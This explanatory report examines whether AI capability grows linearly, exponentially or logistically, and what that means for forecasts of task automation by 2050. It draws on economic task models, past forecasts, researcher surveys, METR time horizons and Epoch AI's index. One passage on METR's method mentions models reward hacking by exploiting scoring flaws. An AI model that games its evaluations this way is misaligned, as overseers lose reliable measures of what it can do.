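# Is linear growth of AI capability a sound assumption for forecasting which tasks are automated by 2050?

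## What does it mean to say that machine advantage grows linearly?

Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, began long before computers, with looms, threshing machines and assembly lines. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have extended it to writing, programming and parts of scientific research. Economists and AI researchers have published many forecasts of which kinds of work machines will take over and when, some reaching as far as 2050.

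Every forecast of which tasks will be automated by 2050 depends on an assumption about how fast machines gain on people. The simplest assumption is linear growth, in which the machines' advantage rises by the same amount each year. A forecaster can then extend the line of recent years to find the date at which the advantage reaches a given level. The main alternative is exponential growth, in which the advantage multiplies by the same factor each year. Choosing one over the other can shift a predicted date by decades. The assumption is easy to state badly because the same machines can improve linearly on one measure and exponentially on another, and because forecasters apply the word "linear" to several different quantities.

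### Tasks, and when a machine takes one over

Economists who study automation usually split a job into tasks, units of work that can be assigned to either a person or a machine. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024), a review of this approach, gives the example of a smartphone. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chip and battery, assembling the parts, checking the result and getting the phone to a buyer. Assembly can be done by craft workers, low-skilled workers, people working with computerised equipment, or robots. The review traces the approach to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which growth comes from innovations that shift production from labour to capital. A 2003 paper by David Autor and colleagues used the approach to argue that computers replace people in routine tasks, those that reduce to explicit rules.

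How finely to divide a job into tasks is partly a matter of choice. O*NET, the US database of occupations, lists teaching the theories and methods of economics as one task of an economist. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks that task into much smaller ones, such as recalling theories, preparing slides, answering students' questions and grading problem sets. A machine might be good at grading years before it can handle questions in a lecture, so a single automation date for "teaching economics" can hide different dates for its parts.

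For any one task there is a simple condition for automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suppose that a firm can produce a task with labour or with capital (here, machines). One unit of labour produces ψl of the task and costs a wage w. One unit of machinery produces ψk and costs r to use. The firm pays w/ψl for each piece of work from a person and r/ψk for each piece from a machine, and it uses the machine when the second figure is no larger than the first. Rearranged, the condition is

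ψk / ψl ≥ r / w.

The left side is machine advantage, the machine's productivity relative to a person's, and the right side is the threshold it has to reach.

In an invented example, a clerk checks 10 invoices an hour and costs $30 an hour, so each invoice costs $3. A software system costs $3 an hour to run, which puts the threshold at 3/30, or 0.1. If the system checks one invoice every two hours to the required standard, its advantage is 0.05, each invoice costs $6, and the clerk keeps the task. At one invoice an hour, the costs are equal. At two an hour, the system's cost per invoice falls to $1.50 and the firm switches, even though the system is still five times slower than the clerk. The term "advantage" is slightly misleading, since a cheap machine can replace a worker at a ratio far below one, and an expensive machine may need a ratio well above one.

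The threshold can also move. If the clerk's wage doubled to $60, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and the system that was too slow before would break even without any improvement.

Jones and Tonetti also make two simplifying assumptions. One is that a task never returns to people once machines have taken it over, which seems reasonable over the periods of a decade or more that they study. The other is that firms switch to machines as soon as the costs are equal, which leaves out the years that firms often take to buy a system and reorganise around it. It therefore helps to distinguish "technically automatable" tasks, which a machine can do to the required standard, from "automated" tasks, which machines do in place of people.

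### Four shapes of growth

Let m(t) stand for machine advantage t years after some starting date. Four shapes cover most of what forecasters assume:

- Linear growth: m(t) = a + bt. The advantage starts at a and gains b every year.
- Exponential growth: m(t) = a·e^(bt). The advantage starts at a and multiplies by e^b every year.
- Step-like growth: m(t) = a + (the sum of all jumps up to time t). The advantage stays flat between jumps.
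- Logistic growth, the usual formula for growth that saturates: m(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t−c))). The curve is S-shaped, with a ceiling at K, and is steepest at time c, when it is halfway up.

Several of these paths can fit a few years of data equally well. The table below, again with invented numbers, shows three paths that start at 1.00 in 2026 and reach 1.44 in 2028. The linear path adds 0.22 a year, the exponential path grows by 20% a year, and the logistic path has a ceiling of 5.

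| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2027 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 2028 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 2032 | 2.32 | 2.99 | 2.57 |
| 2038 | 3.64 | 8.92 | 4.09 |
| 2050 | 6.28 | 79.50 | 4.94 |

For the first two years, the paths differ by at most 0.02, which ordinary measurement error would hide. After twenty-four years, the exponential path is almost 13 times as high as the linear one. The logistic path is still ahead of the linear path in 2038 and falls behind only later, so a ceiling does not by itself mean slower progress over the period a forecast covers.

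*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to workers' evaluations of AI output on text-based tasks from the labour market. It projects that, if recent progress continues, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, at a minimally sufficient level of quality. Rates close to 100% may take several more years. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, the curve would flatten near the top even if the underlying systems kept improving as fast as before.

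### Linear on which scale?

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth. If m(t) = a·e^(bt), then

ln m(t) = ln a + bt,

which is the equation of a straight line. In the table, the logarithm of the exponential path rises by about 0.18 every year from 2026 to 2050. Someone who plots the ratio sees an explosion and someone who plots its logarithm sees a steady climb, and both are looking at the same machines.

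Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the United States, capital's productivity at the tasks it performs has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's productivity at its own tasks. If a gap of exactly 3 points held within a single task, the ratio ψk/ψl would grow exponentially, doubling about every 23 years, while its logarithm would grow linearly, by 0.03 a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate depends on how many tasks machines took over in each period, which they estimated by querying ChatGPT (they call this a "heroic measurement"). In a draft two months earlier, they had put the gap at 5 points or more. The logarithm would grow linearly with either gap, as long as the gap stayed constant.

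The automation condition can also be written on either scale, since ψk/ψl ≥ r/w is equivalent to ln ψk − ln ψl ≥ ln r − ln w. Even a logistic curve becomes straight on a suitable scale. If a success rate p follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rise linearly. On that scale, the distance from 88% to 97% is the same as the distance from 50% to about 82%.

The claim that machine advantage grows linearly is therefore incomplete until the speaker names the scale. Whether capability has one true scale is a separate and harder question. The claim that machine intelligence improves exponentially is incomplete in a similar way. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog objected to it by pointing out that the S&P 500 share index has grown exponentially for over a century, at less than 10% a year. The reader wanted to know the doubling time and how far behind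 people the machines still were.

### Capability, automatable share and adoption

Even with the scale settled, "linear" can describe three different trends. Capability, meaning how well AI systems can do tasks, could rise by equal amounts each year. The share of tasks that are technically automatable could rise by the same number of percentage points each year. Adoption, meaning the share of tasks that machines actually perform, could also rise by a constant number of percentage points. Linear growth in one of these does not imply linear growth in the next, though forecasters sometimes switch between them.

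If m(t) is capability at time t and F(x) is the fraction of tasks whose threshold is x or lower, the automatable share at time t is F(m(t)). How this share changes over time depends as much on the spread of thresholds, F, as on the growth of capability, m.

*Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that assumes machine capability grows linearly. Each task has an intricacy, θ, from 0 to 1, and the machine's payoff minus the person's is 0.3704 + 0.04336t − 4θ, where t is the number of years since 2025. (Jones and Tonetti use a ratio of productivities instead of a difference between payoffs.) The intricacy of the most intricate task that machines take over therefore rises linearly, from θ = 0.093 in 2025 to 0.309 in 2045. The automated share of tasks need not rise linearly, because tasks in the model are concentrated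 around θ = 0.2. At five-year intervals from 2025 to 2045, the share is 10.0%, 21.6%, 34.7%, 47.8% and 59.9%.

Alpay and colleagues describe this as an S-shaped curve, but the share rises by 11.6 to 13.1 points in each interval, so it is nearly straight over these twenty years too. The curve flattens later, and the same formula gives about 91% in 2065, a much smaller gain than in the first two decades. None of this is evidence about the real economy, since Alpay and colleagues picked the parameters to produce roughly 10% at the start and 60% at the end.

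Exponential growth in capability can also produce roughly linear growth in the share of jobs automated. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Lognormal Jobs* supposes that the computing power needed to automate each job follows a lognormal distribution, so the logarithms of these amounts form a bell curve. Computing power that grows exponentially moves along the logarithmic axis at constant speed. It therefore automates a similar number of jobs each year while it crosses the broad middle of the curve, though one standard deviation from the centre the pace is about three-fifths of its peak. Hanson thought the record roughly matched a fairly steady rate of displacement.

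The argument works only if the bell is wide. One commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that many jobs probably use a significant part of the human brain. Their thresholds would then be close together, and machines would take over those jobs in a rush lasting about a decade. A reply argued that real job requirements vary widely. They disagreed only about F, since both accepted exponential growth in computing, and neither had measurements of the thresholds. In a comment on Econlib (2011), Hanson himself predicted that the steady pace would eventually speed up, with a large, sudden effect within a century.

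With a different distribution of task difficulty, exponential growth in capability makes the automated share of work rise quickly at first and then slowly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the automation of AI research and measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it. He measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. He assumes that longer tasks become rarer following a Pareto distribution, so the share of work left to people is proportional to the horizon raised to the power −k. With his central estimate of k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. People are left with 40% of the original amount after one doubling, 16% after two and about 7% after three. His range for k is 0.52 to 1.87, so each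 doubling could automate between 30% and 73% of the remaining work.

Korinek and Suh use the same combination, exponential growth with a Pareto distribution, for their "business-as-usual" scenario, in which full automation never occurs. If they instead put an upper limit on how complex human tasks can be, full automation occurs in finite time.

Adoption depends on more than capability. Korinek and Suh discuss work that societies may reserve for people, such as that of priests and judges. Firms may also wait for prices to fall or for staff to learn a new system. Linear growth in adoption could therefore result from fast capability growth and slow purchasing, or from slow growth in both. Economic output is an even less direct measure of capability. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth picks up only slowly if automation continues to follow past patterns.

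### What a forecast of particular tasks needs

To forecast the overall share of tasks automated, a forecaster needs a growth path for machine advantage and a distribution of task thresholds. To forecast *which* tasks will be automated by 2050, the forecaster also needs to know each task's own threshold. If advantage after t years is a + bt and a task's threshold is a constant T, machines take over the task after (T − a)/b years, so an error in T shifts the forecast date by that error divided by b.

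The forecaster must also decide whether all tasks share one growth path. Tadepalli assumes that they do, and that at any moment an AI system can perform every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. That length alone then determines which tasks can be automated. Jones and Tonetti let productivity change differently from task to task, for both machines and people, so machines can perform several separate ranges of tasks, with people doing the tasks in between. This is more realistic, but the forecaster must estimate a separate path for every task.

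In a second model by Alpay and colleagues, the machine's payoff grows linearly on both routine and complex tasks, but at different assumed rates. For routine tasks it starts at 1.0 in 2025 and gains 0.05 a year, against a constant 0.8 for people, so machines are ahead from the start. For complex tasks it starts at 0.5 and gains 0.02 a year, against 1.2 for people, and it draws level after 35 years, in 2060. A forecaster who measured progress on routine tasks and applied that rate to complex ones would expect machines to draw level after 14 years, in 2039, which is 21 years too early even though growth is linear.

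## Which automation forecasts have assumed a straight line, and how have they fared?

Few forecasters have written down m(t) = a + bt and solved for a date. Most have judged how far machines had come over some period and assumed that the same pace would continue. They differ a good deal in how literally they meant that assumption.

### Moravec's flood

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) compared improving computers to water slowly flooding a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic and rote memorization were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. "At the present rate", he predicted, the peaks would be under water "within another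 half century", or by about 2048.

Moravec did not expect the steady climb that the image suggests. He thought that computing power set the water level, and his graph of computing power per dollar bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. After the war, it doubled every two years; in the 1980s, every 18 months; and by the late 1990s, about every 12 months. He also expected machines to improve much faster in the next fifty years than in the last fifty. He argued that AI research had stalled from 1960 to 1990 because budgets shrank and most AI programs ran throughout that period on machines that performed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

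Moravec's forecast that hardware would match the human brain in the 2020s can be reconstructed from his own figures. He estimated that 1,000 MIPS would match the human retina and that the brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, which left nearly 18 doublings. They would reach 100 million MIPS in 2016 at one doubling a year, in 2024 at one every 18 months, and in 2033 at one every two years.

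One trend in the article is nearly linear. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. If height in the landscape is something like a chess rating, the water can rise steadily while computing power multiplies.

The date of 2048 is still 22 years away, but where the forecast can already be checked, Moravec seems to have misjudged the relative difficulty of tasks more than the pace of progress. He put theorem proving at the level of chess, partly because a program had proved a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996. Computers beat the world chess champion the following year, but research mathematics turned out to be much harder and took almost thirty years more. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*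 (Todd, 2026), AI appears to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

### Hanson's fraction of the distance

Moravec noted that many veteran AI researchers scoffed at his dates and found a few centuries more believable. Robin Hanson turned that kind of judgement into a method in 2012. In his blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that work on probability in AI, his former field, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other researchers he met for similar estimates.

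If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps that pace, it needs T/f years in total and has T/f − T years left. An answer of 10% over twenty years implies 180 more years, and an answer of 5% implies 380. Hanson himself gave a looser estimate of at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries, "at current rates of progress". The table applies the formula to some of the answers he collected.

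| Researcher | Subfield | Year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Implied date of human-level ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | – |
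| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | After 3994 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | After 5997 |

When the fractions are small, the formula is very sensitive to slight differences in the answer. Answering 4% instead of 5% adds a hundred years to the forecast. Cardie and Kautz judged much the same subfield three years apart, and their answers imply dates for human-level language ability that are a century apart.

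The figure people usually quote comes from the research group AI Impacts, whose *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI (HLAI). An answer in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in 20 years yields the same number, because the full distance would take 400 years and 28 of those had passed by 2020. The calculation assumes that progress continues at its average past rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts called these assumptions simplistic.

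It also ran the calculation on a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, with very different results. The median over 107 usable answers was 36 years. The median was 24 years among people with less than ten years in their subfield, 86 among those with at least ten, and 142 among the eight people with at least twenty.

### Measuring progress by the wrong quantity

A savings account shows how a straight line can go this wrong. Say an account starts at $1,000 and grows by 10% a year towards a target of $1 million. After 20 years it holds about $6,700, which is 0.57% of the distance, so Hanson's formula predicts that reaching the target will take almost 3,500 years in total. It actually takes about 72.5 years. If progress is measured by the logarithm of the balance, the account has covered 27.6% of the distance after 20 years, and the same formula gives the right answer.

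The savings account example may also explain why newer researchers' answers imply earlier dates. In year 48 the account holds about $97,000. A saver who extended the trend of the past 20 years in a straight line would expect to wait another 219 years, while one who used only the past five would expect to wait 123. The true wait is about 24.5 years. The 20-year estimate is further off because it includes more of the slow years. AI Impacts suggests this explanation for the gap in its survey, and also suggests that people new to a field may overrate the progress they have seen.

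Another problem with the 372-year figure is that "current rates of progress" depended on fast growth in computing. If the price of a computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and spending on the largest training run grows with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, the largest run after 372 years would use more than 10^53 times as much computation as at the start. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took around 10^23 operations to train, so the total would pass 10^76. This is far more than estimates of all the computation done by animal brains during the evolution that produced human intelligence, and the price trend would hit physical limits long before then. Labour has the same problem, since a workforce of 100,000 researchers growing by 3% a year would reach about 6 billion over the same period.

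Anyone who rejects such totals has to interpret a 5% answer differently. Perceived progress may grow like the balance in the account, so that the last 90% takes much less than nine times as long as the first 10%. The objection is weaker against the 142-year figure from the most experienced researchers in 2016, for which the same arithmetic gives about 10^43 operations. That is still extreme, but more plausible as a requirement.

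Hanson's method is better than the 372-year figure suggests. He asked people about two decades they had watched, which they presumably know better than the future. He also asked about each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the areas that happened to succeed. Of the nine respondents whose views on acceleration AI Impacts could classify, five noticed none. Three of them said the pace was steady and two said it was falling, while the other four said it was rising. Yet on the price trend above, computing became about 400 times cheaper over twenty years. If progress still felt steady, the respondents may already have been judging distance on a logarithmic scale, and extending their estimates in a straight line would be correct. On that reading, the absurd computing totals mean that the inputs will stop growing before AI reaches human level,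 which would delay its arrival.

That defence is coherent, but it works only if the 5% figure is about right, which it was not for language. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 was a system that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% salient. Commercial AI models now describe video routinely. In 2014, the AI researcher Peter Norvig told Hanson that deeper question answering still had far to go. According to Todd, by September 2026 AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions.

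Cardie's answer of 20% for language amounts to one percentage point a year, so a straight line from it reaches only 33% in 2026. If AI has by now roughly reached human level at language work as researchers conceived it in 1993, then either 20% was too low and she should have said about 61%, or 20% was fair and progress later sped up. At a growth rate of 13% a year, it would go from 20% to 100% in thirteen years. Her answer alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But Kautz reported a noticeable acceleration in language over the five years before 2016, which suggests that at least part of the error came from assuming a straight line.

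Results in the other subfields are mixed. Constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling) was already past human level when Hanson asked. Husfeldt's answer implied that understandable explanation would take thousands of years, but chatbots were explaining things to the public in plain language within about five years, although a fluent explanation need not reflect how the system reached its answer. The robotics answers look better, since as far as public demonstrations show, no robot in 2026 matches human hands across ordinary household and building work. However, Dollar and Legault both saw progress accelerating, so neither gave much support to extending their figures in a straight line.

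### A straight decade for the share of tasks

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*) asked people attending three AI conferences directly what share of tasks AI could feasibly automate, and received 164 complete responses. The median respondent thought that AI could do 21.5% of the tasks people were then paid to do, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. That is nearly linear growth, at 3.7 percentage points a year for the first five years and 4.0 for the next five.

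At its average pace, the line would reach 100% around 2039, but the respondents did not expect that pace to continue. Their median estimate was 25 years until AI systems would have a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of tasks, and 50 years for 99%. Those answers come from a differently worded question, so combining them with the first three is rough, but doing so implies that the pace drops to 2 percentage points a year after 2028 and to less than 0.4 after 2043. The respondents expected something like the upper half of an S-curve, nearly straight for the first decade.

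The forecast for the end of 2026 works out at about 54%. Nobody has measured the true share across all paid work. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%, but this figure is no substitute because it measures adoption and counts assistance rather than replacement.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of their current work. Extending the 2018 line at its later pace gives 68% of all tasks for 2030. The line's starting figure of 21.5% has the same weakness as the rest, because it was a median of guesses about 2018. If the true share in 2018 was 10%, a forecast with exactly the right slope would still have been more than ten points too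 high ever since.

### The dates researchers give

Researchers asked to forecast a date may assume linear progress even when the survey doesn't require it. In the 2016 survey, the straight-line calculation from fractional progress gave 2056, and so did the median researcher when asked directly when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. This match is consistent with researchers extending the pace they remembered, but it could be a coincidence, and AI Impacts notes that other wordings of the question gave less consistent results.

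*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) averaged the respondents' probability curves instead of taking the median date, which moved the 2016 result to 2061. Later rounds used the same method, so the dates below are comparable. Each is the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance.

| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | All occupations fully automatable |
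|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by thirteen years in a single year. (The 2022 survey's organisers originally reported 2059 and later revised their data cleaning.) The 2023 survey drew on more conferences and journals than before, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found no notable effect of this on opinion. The 2023 forecast, made after ChatGPT's release, is within a year of Moravec's.

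The exact years are not very reliable. In 2023, researchers asked to give probabilities for set years put the halfway point 34 years away, while those asked to give years for set probabilities put it 17 years away. The two columns of the table describe nearly the same event but differ by about 70 years. The change between rounds is better evidence than any single date, because the wording of the main questions stayed much the same.

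A fourth round followed in 2024, and the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes the phrase "sooner than we thought". But researchers' forecasts for mathematics did not move earlier. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, in 2050. Todd reports that the median forecast in the 2024 round was about 2054. AI appears to have solved such a problem less than two years after that round. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

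Other experts were divided on the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Outside mathematics, researchers in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and it did so some years early. They also expected it to drive trucks by 2027 and perform surgery by 2053, but neither date has arrived.

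Todd reviewed his own missed forecasts and identified two errors that the surveys do not separate. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. First, he set the slope too low, because he often placed his forecasts halfway between the trend from before 2024 and the faster one since. Second, he used the wrong scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. The starting score was known in both cases, so both errors were in how he projected progress from it.

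A steeper slope may not last either. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the evaluation organisation METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is now roughly double its historical pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Many expert forecasts from 2026 have proved cautious in the short run. In a panel survey from April 20 to May 11, the median expert expected AI's time horizon on software tasks, at 80% reliability, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The same experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives before 2100.

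Some forecasters have not underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts for 2025 on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

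## What shape do the measured trends have?

Hanson's colleagues and the researchers in the surveys mostly judged AI's progress from memory. Two sets of measurements now cover enough years to show the shape of that progress. METR estimates the length of software task that each leading AI model can complete, and these lengths have grown exponentially or faster. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score rose nearly linearly until late 2024, and has risen nearly linearly since then at more than twice the earlier rate.

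### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the latest results, explains the method. METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can mark the result. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For example, a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

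The professionals come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

Next, METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff adjust the scaffold using a small practice set of tasks, then run the model six times on every task in the main set. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model can process. Staff also look for reward hacks, runs in which the model gained points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the scores for those runs.

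METR now has a success rate for each task and a length for each task, and it fits a logistic curve to the relation between them. If t is the length of a task, the curve can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds of success are then β(ln h − ln t), a straight line in the logarithm of task length. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose that a model has a horizon of two hours and that β is 1. The curve then gives it an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. METR finds the 80% horizon from the same curve, and in this invented case it would be 30 minutes.

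A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

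### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and published new estimates for 14 models in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The table gives the doubling time under each version. The new version reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.

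| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both versions show faster growth in the later periods. An exponential trend with a constant doubling time would give the same figure in every row, apart from noise, so the horizon seems to have grown faster than exponentially. But the exact pace depends on the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

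The choice of tasks matters much less for whether the horizon grows linearly in hours. In its original paper, METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. A hyperbolic curve rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential curve fitted much better than either alternative.

Results from later models support rejecting the straight line. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes in February 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches 82 minutes in November 2025, and an exponential curve reaches 178 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, is 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. The linear projection is far below that interval, and the exponential projection is just inside it. The case for rejecting the hyperbolic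 curve is weaker, because METR made that comparison when the faster growth had only just begun.

METR did not fit a logistic curve to the trend over time, although Ge, Bastani and Bastani have. (METR does use a logistic curve to relate a single model's success to task length.) METR's reasons are that it has seen no sign of growth slowing and that the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential one. Small changes in the data would therefore greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that the data cannot rule one out.

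The longest horizons are the least certain. In January 2026, METR's task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. If measured horizons flatten or jump above that level, the cause could be the tasks instead of the models.

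METR updated its measurements in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

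Equal proportional gains in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. From 2023 to early 2025, the best models' horizons rose through most of the easier range, on METR's estimates, and then grew faster through the harder one, so the doubling times may understate the recent acceleration.

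### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark can track progress only for a short time. A weak model and a very weak model both score about 0%, while a strong model and a very strong model both score about 100%. Epoch AI gets around this by joining around 40 benchmarks of different difficulty with item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and university tests. It assumes that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. If random guessing earns nothing, the expected score is

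score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores it has collected. It can therefore compare the capabilities of two models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used for each.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 would score 73%, 88% and 95%. Each model is 10 points more capable than the last, but the gains in score shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7. Someone who followed only this benchmark would think progress was slowing.

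The scale's numbers are arbitrary and have no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though whether benchmark scores can support that claim is open to dispute. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds data, so old scores can shift slightly.

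When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon.

### Two straight lines

Epoch AI has estimated the ECI trend in more than one way, and each time it found that progress sped up in 2024. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, it found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

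In a later analysis of scores from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that did so. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles about every four months for reasoning models and every ten months for the others.

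The slower slope, from before reasoning models, is 8 points in the first analysis and 6 in the second, partly because they begin at different times. The first includes the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about 7 points in the year to March 2023, while the second begins with GPT-4. The slopes since reasoning models appeared, 15 and 14, are nearly the same.

The reasoning line also starts higher. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. Later records stayed close to the reasoning line, as this selection shows.

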